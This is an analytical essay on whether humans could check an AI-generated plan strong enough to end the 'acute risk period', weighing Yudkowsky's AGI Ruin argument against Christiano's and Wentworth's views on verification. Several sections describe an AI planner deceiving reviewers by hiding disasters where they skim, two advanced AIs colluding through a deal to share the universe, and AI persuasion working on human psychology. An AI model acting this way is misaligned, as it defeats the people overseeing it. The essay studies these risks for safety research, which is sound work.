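# Must any plan strong enough to end the acute AI risk period be too complex for people to check?

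## The acute risk period, pivotal acts and what it means to check a plan

In AI safety research, the acute risk period is the time during which some developer could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Researchers who expect such a period are mostly thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning. Some of them doubt that people can end the period unaided, and have considered having a powerful AI devise or carry out a plan to do so. The question is whether people could check an AI-made plan before anyone acted on it, or whether any plan strong enough to end the period must be too complex for them to check.

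This is now a near-term question, because people who give AI models professional work may soon ask them for strategy as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the group, which tracks AI progress, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work from its own office and published the results on November 17, 2026. Some of the people who build the models are uneasy about how fast this is happening. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank).

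### Why some researchers expect a period of acute danger

The worry begins with the number of developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. He showed no calculation behind those numbers, but there is now some evidence on how closely developers follow one another. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These gaps are only between released models, and a company's unreleased models may be further ahead. Benchmark scores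 also do not measure the ability to cause a catastrophe.

More developers can train a capable model as the compute (processing power) it requires falls. Better algorithms, data and training techniques reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains, but the rate is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that nearly agree, with the compute needed halving every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the halving time at about two months. That analysis tracks the least compute yet used to reach each capability level, then averages the trends using weights that the author chose by judgment. Over two years, halving every eight months cuts the compute needed to one eighth, while halving every two months cuts it to roughly one four-thousandth.

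Developing frontier models is still getting more expensive, even though matching them later is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If catastrophic capability lies at some fixed level, the first developer to reach it may need an enormous budget, but later developers may not.

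Yudkowsky argues that this is dangerous because one failure is enough to kill everyone. Engineers usually learn from failures, and they can learn from those of weak AI systems, but nobody would be left to learn from this one. Developers therefore have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", and each additional developer adds another first try. Suppose that six developers each run an independent 5% risk of catastrophe (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Real developers borrow each other's methods, so their failures would not be independent, but the calculation illustrates why one careful company is not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

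Plenty of researchers think the danger is smaller than Yudkowsky does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. When told to assume that AI comes to outperform humans at every task, a large minority of respondents (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

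MIRI staff were using the phrase "acute risk period" by December 2017. In a fundraising and strategy update, MIRI (2017) argued that humanity would need a "stable period" to work out what a good long-run future looks like, because people tend to make irreversible decisions badly under severe time pressure. To reach that stable period, humanity would first have to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected that some new technology would make this possible, and that a "minimal aligned AGI" would help to develop it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level or better across intellectual work generally, and an aligned AI is one that reliably acts as people intend. "Minimal" meant that the system would have only the abilities the job required, since MIRI expected each further ability to make alignment harder. MIRI (2024) still hoped for a megaproject "aimed at ending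 the acute risk period", but by then its strategy had changed and it was putting much of its hope in governments.

### Pivotal acts and passive safety

The 2017 strategy depended on using AI to carry out a pivotal act. This is a single large action, usually by a developer using powerful AI, that prevents others from building a catastrophic AI. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any action that greatly improves humanity's long-run prospects, but only the narrow sense describes a way to end the acute risk period.

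Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy every GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip on which developers train and run most large AI models. He does not recommend this. The machines would have to work everywhere in a complicated world, which he thinks would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as "a mild overestimate" of the power it would take to stop someone else from destroying the world a few months or years later. When someone proposes a way to build a safe AI, one can therefore ask whether that AI could do anything about as hard as shutting down every GPU on Earth. Yudkowsky chose that level of difficulty by his own judgment, and people who accept everything else he says could reasonably set it lower.

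An AI is passively safe if it is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, rather than because its builders designed it to refrain. Yudkowsky gives a sponge as an example of a passively safe object and contrasts it with a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. He thinks any AI that performs a pivotal act would be like the reactor core, because it would be able to kill everyone and its builders would be relying on their design to prevent that.

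A weak pivotal act, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act", would escape that predicament. It is a hypothetical pivotal act that needs AI but can be done with AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky imagines releasing a chatbot on social media to supply scientifically literate arguments. That might be harmless and even useful, but it is not pivotal because it would not stop a rival laboratory. A treaty that governments could draft and enforce with existing tools might well stop the laboratory, but it would not need AI, so it is not a weak pivotal act. Yudkowsky holds that there are no weak pivotal acts, and the argument that no plan is both strong enough and checkable relies heavily on that claim.

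Whether an AI is passively safe, though, doesn't determine whether people can check its plans. A dangerous AI might propose a plan that fits on one page, and a harmless one might produce ten thousand pages that nobody can follow.

### Ending the period, or something less

Many proposals aim to do less than end the acute risk period, and a short calculation shows how they differ from those that aim to end it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *r* in each year of the period. Over *T* years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. If *r* is 2%, a figure invented for illustration, and the period lasts 20 years, that chance is 33%.

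Managing the period means lowering *r* while the danger persists, for example by catching misbehaving AI systems early. Halving *r* brings the total down to 18%. Shortening the period means lowering *T*, perhaps through faster research on alignment, and halving *T* has almost exactly the same effect. Delaying the period changes neither number directly, although people may use the extra years to prepare. Ending the period means that from some date on, something reliably prevents the catastrophe, so *r* drops close to zero and stays there.

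It is easy to confuse managing the acute risk period with ending it, because surviving a crisis can feel like solving the problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, distinguishes the two, arguing that humanity has to get through a specific emergency and then change how it governs advanced AI, with robust solutions instead of local patches.

Possible delays range from months to decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Their own proposal, a worldwide agreement, is meant to postpone superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), action by the American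 and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A delay of decades starts to look like an end to the acute risk period. By the definition, an agreement that reliably stopped every developer would end the period for as long as it held, but making it hold would be difficult. Yudkowsky argues that, because the cost of building powerful AI keeps falling, restraint by the powerful developers only postpones the deadline unless progress in both chips and software halts worldwide. Under a fixed cap on training compute, developers could still build more capable models every year as their methods improved, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as the size of training runs.

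### Four ways to check a plan

Checking a plan, or human verification, means people establishing before the plan is carried out that it is safe enough and likely to work. (Treaty verification, by contrast, means establishing that the parties to an agreement are keeping it.) But "check" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about whether an AI's plan is checkable may have different meanings in mind. The design for a road bridge illustrates all four.

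The most demanding kind of check is to understand all of the plan's effects. For the bridge, that would include which villages turn into suburbs, which ferry operator goes bankrupt, and what the piers do to the riverbed and the fish over forty years. Towns build bridges even though no engineer knows all this about any of them.

Confirming that the plan reaches a stated goal is much easier. If the bridge has to carry two lanes of forty-ton trucks for a century, an engineer can compare the loads with the strength of the steel, and a second engineer can repeat the calculation. This check covers only the goal as written, so a bridge can meet its specification and still be in the wrong place. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems, with "validation" as part of defining a system's purpose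 and "verification" as assessing whether the system works as specified.

People can also confirm that the plan avoids stated harms. The bridge must not fall down in a storm, block shipping or flood the fields upstream. This check is only as good as the list of harms. If nobody has considered that a steady wind can set a deck swinging, the bridge may pass every test and then shake itself to pieces. A proposal to build nothing would also pass, because it causes none of these harms, but it wouldn't get anyone across the river.

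In the 2022 proposal *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad suggested a way to check an AI's plan without fully understanding it. People and AI tools would build a mathematical model of the world, which a group of humans would understand about as well as people understand existing science. People would also choose a set of features of possible futures, such that keeping all of them near zero would make human survival very likely. A computer procedure would then look for high-confidence bounds on how the plan performs against the model and these features. People would have to understand the model and the features, but not every step of the plan.

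The remaining way to check a plan is to test it in stages. Bridge builders drill into the riverbed before pouring foundations, and park loaded trucks on the finished span before opening it to traffic. They see what happens instead of having to predict it, and they can stop after a bad result. This works if the early stages are enough like the later ones to be informative, and if the builders can survive a failure at any stage. If a plan's decisive step happens once, everywhere, that step can't be tested in stages.

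Whichever kind of checking people choose, they must also decide what counts as "safe enough", and even writers at MIRI have set very different thresholds. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Yudkowsky was comparing his figure with what he regarded as near-certain death, whereas Scher and colleagues were advising governments that could still choose to stop. But a plan with a 20% chance of killing everyone would meet his standard and not theirs, however well people had checked it.

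## The argument that no plan is both strong enough and checkable

Yudkowsky thinks people could not check an AI-made plan strong enough to end the acute risk period, even against a threshold as lenient as his. He gives his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list on MIRI's website. Points 4 to 7 are about how powerful an AI must be to end the period. Points 28 to 30 are about whether people can judge the output of an AI that powerful, and point 36 illustrates the difficulty with an air conditioner. Each point is only about a paragraph long, and Yudkowsky never arranges them as premises and a conclusion, so any formal version is partly a reconstruction.

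### Safe systems and useful ones

In points 4 and 6, Yudkowsky argues that rivals soon catch up with a careful developer, so someone has to perform a pivotal act. In point 5, he argues that a modest AI would not be enough. People often ask him why developers don't use AI only for some task X that seems safe. He nearly always answers either that X takes powerful thinking, so the AI is not passively safe, or that X is harmless but doesn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

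Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* works through an example as a dialogue. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many entries on AI safety.) Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob worries that it could manipulate whoever reads the answers, so Alice keeps adding restrictions until the AI may only output proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A simple program checks each proof, reports a 1 or a 0, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work but says the system is now useless. Alice replies that it could advance mathematics by two centuries. Bob answers that his own field, AI alignment, would gain a month at most, because the hard part is thinking up the right theorems. If Alice lets the AI suggest theorems too, it could again influence how people build later AIs, which is the danger she was trying to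 remove.

In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei argue that people could not all agree to build only theorem-provers like this one, because humanity lacks the coordination to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely. They still treat the search for a limited but sufficient AI as an open problem. They would accept, for example, an AI with very few options, one of which is a trustworthy answer that people could not have found otherwise. In point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky is much less open to the possibility and writes, "There are no pivotal weak acts." Part of his evidence is that people have looked for one and failed, which suggests that none exists but doesn't prove it.

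The word "weak" has confused some readers. It describes the ability of the AI that carries out the act, not how much damage the act does. *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a question on an internet forum, asks about nanobots that eat only "evil AGIs". These would do less damage than nanobots that eat every GPU, but designing them would probably take at least as capable an AI, because they would have to find and recognize dangerous AIs anywhere on Earth.

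### From weak AIs to checkable plans

It seems a developer could use a dangerous AI without trusting it, by cutting it off from the world, asking it for a written plan, and acting on the plan only after people had checked it. If they checked well enough, it wouldn't matter whether the AI was aligned.

In point 30, Yudkowsky argues that this route fails. If people can't already perform a pivotal act, the AI has to supply something they lack, which he takes to be knowledge. The AI must at least know, as people do not, that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. He infers that people can't work out all the results of those actions from their own understanding of the world. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could safely use once they had checked it.

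Yudkowsky calls such an output another form of weak pivotal act. The AI that writes the plan may be enormously powerful, but a checkable plan, like a pivotal act by a weak AI, would let people end the acute risk period without having to align a dangerous AI. A weak AI would be unable to do the harm, and people would catch the harm in a checkable plan before carrying it out. He thinks that people who accept only plans they can follow give up the ability that made the AI worth asking.

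### The argument in three sets

Three sets of plans make the argument easier to test:

- *W* contains the plans that would end the acute risk period if someone carried them out.
- *C* contains the plans that people can check.
- *D* contains the plans that people could carry out now without AI.

The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: every plan in both *W* and *C* is also in *D* (*W* ∩ *C* ⊆ *D*).
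- Premise 2: no plan in *W* is in *D* (*W* ∩ *D* = ∅).
- Conclusion: no plan is in both *W* and *C* (*W* ∩ *C* = ∅).

The argument is valid. Suppose some plan were in both *W* and *C*. By Premise 1 it would also be in *D*, but Premise 2 rules out any plan in both *W* and *D*, so no such plan can exist. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise or show that one of the letters changes meaning partway through the argument. A single plan that was clearly in both *W* and *C* would show that the argument fails, even before anyone worked out which premise was false.

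Premise 1 is narrower than the claim that people can check only what they could have done themselves. That broader claim is false, and Alice's theorem-prover is a counterexample, because a simple program can confirm a proof that no person would have found. But a proof like that doesn't end the acute risk period, so it isn't in *W* and leaves Premise 1 untouched. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputes even the narrower claim, on the ground that checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it.)

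Premise 1 matters most to someone deciding whether to ask an AI for a plan. If it is true, any strong plan that people can check is one they could have carried out without the AI. Premise 2 adds that no such plan exists at present.

### Why people might be unable to check a strong plan

Yudkowsky also notes, in point 29 of his list, that an AI's output has to pass through the real world, which people only partly understand, before it has its real consequences. In an example from earlier in the list, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and someone mixes the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble themselves into a microscopic factory. People at those companies could read every letter of the sequences without learning what the proteins would build.

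Point 28 supports his argument less. In it he argues that people can't mentally check all the possibilities an AI examines, but someone checking one plan doesn't need to check the plans the AI discarded.

Deception makes checking harder. Yudkowsky notes that people couldn't guarantee they had understood all the effects of a plan by an unaligned human who was as smart as they are and trying to fool them. Someone reviewing a 300-page contract can probably skim some pages if an honest lawyer drafted it, but a dishonest lawyer will put a harmful clause on whichever page the reviewer is likely to skim. So the reviewer of a deceptive plan may have to understand nearly all of it just to rule out one kind of disaster.

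A second AI could help review the design. Yudkowsky replies in point 35 that two sufficiently advanced AIs could make a deal, in which the designer commits to sharing half the universe with a reviewer that approves the design. He says human-level AIs could not make this deal, because the reviewer must be able to verify the designer's commitment. His objection therefore doesn't apply to reviewers of roughly human ability, although they might miss a trap in the design.

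People can see the whole of a design and still not understand it. In point 36, Yudkowsky imagines showing a correct design for an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. An air conditioner compresses a fluid, which makes it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The fluid then expands, turns cold and cools the room. A thirteenth-century reader could trace every pipe in the drawing and have no reason to expect cold air, because the machine depends on physical laws that people had not yet discovered.

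*Strong uncontainability* gives a fuller version, set in the tenth century. Asked how to cool a house, people of that time might suggest moving somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room. Even with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they wouldn't expect it to work until someone told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. The obstacle is missing background knowledge and has little to do with complexity, so even a short, simple plan could be impossible to check.

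The example also has limits. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which moves the scene to the eleventh century, has people see a sketch of the machine, but nobody runs it for them or explains how it works. If somebody switched it on, these people would feel the cold air within minutes and could approve of the machine without understanding it. Yudkowsky answers that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. That is a good answer for a sudden worldwide act, but not for a plan that can begin in one city.

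Explanation might help too. A patient teacher could show a medieval blacksmith that air gets hot when squeezed, and build from there to how an air conditioner works. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence could teach people in the same way. People might be as unable to follow its lessons as a chimpanzee would be to follow lessons about air conditioners. A deceptive teacher could also mix false lessons with true ones, although people could test many of the lessons for themselves.

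How much people know also varies by subject. *Strong uncontainability* accepts that chemists know enough to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, however clever the person or machine attempting it. A plan to count chips and inspect data centers wouldn't obviously rely on undiscovered physics, but it would rely on how officials and engineers behave. Yudkowsky singles out the human mind as a subject people understand so poorly that they should expect to lose to strategies they couldn't make sense of even after seeing them.

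### Why people cannot already end the period

Yudkowsky supports Premise 2 mostly by pointing to rivals. In point 7 he argues that people can't solve the problem right now because their opponents don't want to be stopped and are "on roughly the same level". A company that tried to shut down its competitors with today's methods would face opponents with comparable money and talent. Even if it succeeded, smaller developers would keep catching up.

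Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But they don't have that textbook, he argues, and may not get a second try. The set *C* therefore contains what people can check in the time available, and it could grow as science advances.

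The argument also doesn't show that a purely human plan can't work. Point 30 exempts anything people "can go do right now", and Premise 2 concerns what they can do today. If governments became willing to do something they now refuse to do, a plan could move into *D* without help from AI.

Finally, a plan that people can't check may still be a good one. If they had strong reasons to trust the AI, they could carry out its plan much as a patient takes a drug without knowing the chemistry. Yudkowsky argues that checking plans can't replace aligning the AI that writes them.

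### Where the argument could give way

The most visible gap is in point 30. Yudkowsky argues that people can't work out *all* the results of an AI's actions, and concludes that its output isn't checkable. If *C* contains only plans whose every effect people understand, Premise 1 is quite plausible, but *C* then excludes almost everything people have ever done, including building bridges. The conclusion would be true but not very alarming. The conclusion is alarming if *C* contains every plan that people can show to be safe enough and likely to work, but Premise 1 then needs more support than point 30 provides. By Yudkowsky's own lenient threshold, a check wouldn't even have to show that the plan was very safe. His best reply is that a deceptive planner could hide a disaster anywhere in the plan, but that makes the argument depend on the AI being deceptive as well as smart.

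The definition of *D* causes more trouble, because people might be unable to carry out a plan for several reasons. They may not know how. They may know how but lack the labor, as with a plan whose steps are all familiar but would take experts a million years to complete. Or they may have the knowledge and the labor, but the governments that would have to act don't want to.

Premise 1 looks strongest when *D* is about know-how, because someone who understands a plan well enough to check it can often see how to carry it out. But if *D* includes everything people could do once someone had explained it to them, Premise 2 has to cover plans nobody has thought of yet, and the failure to find a counterexample so far is weak evidence for that premise. When *D* is about labor or political will, Premise 2 becomes easier to believe and Premise 1 harder, because a government can understand a treaty and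 still not sign it. For example, Scher and colleagues think MIRI's proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if implemented today, but that the political will for it does not yet exist.

A defender of the argument can reply that an AI would still have to supply whatever is missing. If it supplies political will by persuading people, the plan works through human psychology, where Yudkowsky thinks people are least able to see what an AI is doing to them. If it supplies labor, people have to check a million years of work, and spot checks are unreliable when the AI can predict what they are likely to miss. These problems are serious, but they don't affect every plan equally. For example, an AI might make governments more willing to act by giving them evidence their own scientists could confirm.

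It also matters whether one actor or many would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky's point about rivals of similar ability applies to a single developer acting against the others, but not in the same way to a plan the rivals carry out together, because they are no longer opponents. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts point 7 but argues that many institutions could together achieve what a pivotal act is supposed to achieve, without any one of them performing such an act. Its author thinks this would be safer for relations between laboratories and militaries, but does not predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems involved. For joint plans, Premise 2 therefore rests on a judgment about politics, and political conditions can change much faster than the limits of human understanding.

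### How Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then they were mainly arguing against a different use of AI, in which companies have AI work out how to align superintelligence. The book's main objection is that an AI able to solve this problem would be "too smart, too dangerous" to trust, while a human-level AI couldn't solve it.

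In the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer as a "secondary argument" that people can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. They add that developers who keep rejecting an AI's flawed proposals may only be selecting for proposals too complicated for them to find the flaws in. Their wording is a little softer than Yudkowsky's in 2022. He wrote then that no checkable pivotal output exists, whereas he and Soares call it "extremely unlikely" that researchers could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or honest solutions from traps.

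*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, rejects the choice between a useless AI and an untrustworthy one. Its author thinks AI systems that people could trust with year-long research tasks would be enough. These systems would align slightly more capable successors, which would then do the same, so the first generation would not need to do much more work than people can evaluate. One commenter objected that small risks accumulate along such a chain. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, as in the commenter's example, it has only about a 55% chance of surviving thirty steps. The commenter also objected that the chain has to start with an aligned system, which nobody has yet.

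Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from experience. They think AI researchers have shown little ability to tell good alignment plans from bad ones, even with years to consider them and nobody trying to fool them. But this evidence also counts against their preferred policy of halting the development of superintelligence. *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* raises the objection that if people would fail to check human safety work even with plenty of time, they would also fail to solve various problems during a long pause. Yudkowsky could answer that a pause of many decades would let researchers experiment and recover from their mistakes. But that would mean people can learn to check such work, which leaves deception by the AI and shortage of time as the stronger reasons to doubt that they could check a superintelligence's plan.

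## Whether a plan people can check is one they could have carried out unaided

Premise 1 holds that any strong plan people can check is one they could already carry out without AI. But people often judge things they couldn't have made. A diner who can't cook can tell that soup is burnt, although perhaps not that it is poisoned. This weakens the common-sense argument for the premise, which is that someone who doesn't know enough to come up with a plan presumably doesn't know enough to judge it either.

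### Finding an answer and checking one

A small puzzle shows how much harder it can be to find a solution than to check one. A town council must approve or reject each of three proposals: a bridge, a ferry and a market on the far bank. Its decisions must satisfy two rules.

- Build the bridge, or run the ferry, or don't open the market (because customers need a way across).
- Don't build the bridge, or don't run the ferry, or open the market (because the town can't afford both crossings without the market's rent).

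Three yes-or-no choices give 2³ = 8 combinations. Suppose someone suggests building the bridge and opening the market, with no ferry. Building the bridge satisfies the first rule and leaving out the ferry satisfies the second, so the council can accept the suggestion after two short checks.

Each additional proposal doubles the number of combinations, so *n* proposals give 2ⁿ. With 100 proposals there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking a single combination gets only slightly harder as proposals are added. If the council has 400 rules that mention three proposals each, a clerk has to look up at most 1,200 answers, which is a day's work.

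Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT. They can solve many large puzzles without trying every combination, but no known method is fast on all of them. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to do this that is much faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed group by looking up just 44,850 pairs.

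Both problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, and it was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes they differ, as do most people who study the question. If they are right, finding an answer to some problems will always be much harder than checking one.

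If an AI gave a council the combination to a lock, the council could easily check it by trying it, even though it could not have found the combination unaided. The check would work no matter how clever the AI was or whether it was honest.

### Christiano and Wentworth

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to *AGI Ruin*, calls the claim that people couldn't check an AI's pivotal output "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". His main reason is experience of research and development, where he thinks checking a solution is far easier than finding one in virtually every field. When readers asked for examples, he answered that computer scientists can recognize an important paper they could not have written, and that confirming that general relativity explains the known phenomena is much easier than coming up with the theory. Someone who buys a graphics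 chip can test it by running programs on it, without knowing how to make one.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed six months later in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He points out that NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P and NP differ, that only shows that checking can be easier than finding for problems of that kind. He also gives a case where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

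Christiano replied in the comments with an analogy to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, an inspector needs very precise instruments to check it, and may also have to settle what "tall" means. But the inspector can instead ask for a twelve-inch pile, which is easy to make and easy to check. Similarly, a customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can ask for one that obviously does. For an AI's plans, this would mean that people only need the AI to offer one good plan they can judge, even if they can't judge every plan.

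Wentworth thinks that asking again works badly if the supplier is trying to fool the customer, because the supplier will look for a program that seems obviously fine and isn't. He explains Christiano's everyday examples by saying that people mostly delegate work that is easy to check. He also argues that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He writes that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either.

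Christiano and Wentworth came closest to agreeing about software security. It is very hard to establish that a program is secure, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while a defender has to look everywhere. But Christiano argued that once somebody points to a flaw, others can confirm it quickly, if necessary by using it to break in, so people could have AI systems search for flaws in other AI systems' work. He asked for a case in which a flaw was hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known cases was very weak evidence, because people would usually fail to notice them. Christiano answered that one can look for problems that take ten or a hundred hours to notice. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople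 could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. He had not seen any attack that took a lot of time or expertise to recognize.

Another commenter asked how this process could ever finish, since people can keep fixing the flaws an AI points out without ever establishing that the plan is safe. The council's puzzle shows why establishing safety is a different kind of problem from confirming a flaw. Suppose that 40 uncertain events (a spring flood, a ferry strike) could each happen or not. That makes about 1.1 trillion possible futures, and a set of proposals is safe only if none of those futures ends in disaster. Anyone who has found a disastrous future can describe it in a few lines, and the council can confirm it in an afternoon. But failing to find one doesn't show that the proposals are safe, because one may exist where nobody has looked.

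Engineers often design things so that they don't have to check every possible future one by one. A bridge that can carry the heaviest permitted load can carry all the lighter ones too. This supports Christiano's idea of sending back whatever is hard to judge, provided that a plan can be designed this way and still be strong enough to end the acute risk period.

Christiano and Wentworth are also partly answering different questions, because checking a plan can be far easier than finding one and still not be reliable enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI produces 1,000 plans, of which 10 are good, and reviewers accept 95% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones. They accept about 10 good plans and 50 bad ones, so five out of six accepted plans are bad. These reviewers are much better at recognizing good plans than at devising them, but their approval is too unreliable to act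 on. If they accepted only 0.1% of the bad plans, about nine in ten accepted plans would be good.

This calculation treats the reviewers' mistakes as random. A planner that knew which bad plans they tend to miss could send them only those, and then their average record wouldn't predict how well they judge its plans. So Christiano is right that Premise 1 can't rest on a general rule about finding and checking, and Wentworth is right that the everyday examples don't show that people could check this kind of plan.

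### What people lack when they cannot act alone

People may be unable to carry out a plan alone because they lack knowledge, labor or agreement, and how plausible Premise 1 is depends on which one is missing. Yudkowsky's argument is about a lack of knowledge.

The simplest case is a plan that people can check but lack the labor to produce in time. Suppose an engineering design uses only standard steps but takes 2 million engineer-hours to produce. Fifty engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year would need 20 years. If checking the design takes 5% as much work as producing it, they can check it in one year. If the danger is five years away, they have time to check an AI's design but not to produce it themselves.

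More generally, suppose a design takes *H* hours to produce, checking takes a fraction *f* of that, people can supply *S* hours a year, and they have *T* years. They can check the design but not produce it whenever

*fH*/*S* ≤ *T* < *H*/*S*.

With the figures above, that covers any deadline of at least one year and less than 20. If the deadline is two years, checking can take at most 10% of the work of producing the design. *f* is smaller if the AI documents its work clearly and larger if the engineers suspect it of hiding something. In the second case *f* could exceed 1, since working out what a stranger's design really does sometimes takes longer than starting again.

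A defender of Premise 1 might say that this is only a shortage of money. A thousand engineers could produce the design in a year, so the plan was already in *D* (the set of plans people could carry out without AI). That may be true if the work can be split into parts that people can do at the same time. It is less convincing if later parts have to wait for earlier ones, or if the world doesn't have a thousand people with the right training.

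Mathematics has a recent example of a task held up by a lack of labor. Mathematicians had known for decades how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody had written out the whole proof in a form that let a computer check every step. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. At the Kepler project's pace, people would have needed about 520 work-years to write that many lines.

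The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's achievement, because AI systems tend to write longer proofs than necessary. In another project that Hales describes, pruning cut an AI's proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The same reduction here would still leave more than 200 work-years.

People may also be unable to carry out a plan because governments haven't agreed to it. If a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would end the acute risk period, it is a strong plan that people can check but can't now carry out, so Premise 1 is false. Yudkowsky could reply that governments could sign it tomorrow if they wanted to. But then the treaty belongs in *D*, and Premise 2, that no plan in *D* is strong enough, is false instead. Either way, the conclusion that no plan is both strong and checkable fails. A narrower conclusion, about plans for which people need an AI, could still hold.

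An AI could also help governments a little in reaching agreement. A treaty with 30 optional clauses has about a billion possible versions. An AI could search for one that meets every government's stated requirements, and each government could check the result against its own list. This only helps if an acceptable version exists, and there may be none if one government is determined to keep building more powerful AI.

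### Proofs that people had not found

Missing knowledge is the hardest case for critics of Premise 1, and mathematics supplied a great deal of evidence on it in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) picks out several results, including a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers and a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some puzzles.

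Both of those came with a machine-checked proof, meaning one written so that a small, trusted program can confirm every step. The program was Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's post on Xena, a blog about learning to use Lean. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and OpenAI withdrew it within a day, along with two others that depended on it. None of the three had Lean code.

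Mistakes like this can last much longer when people check proofs only by reading them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

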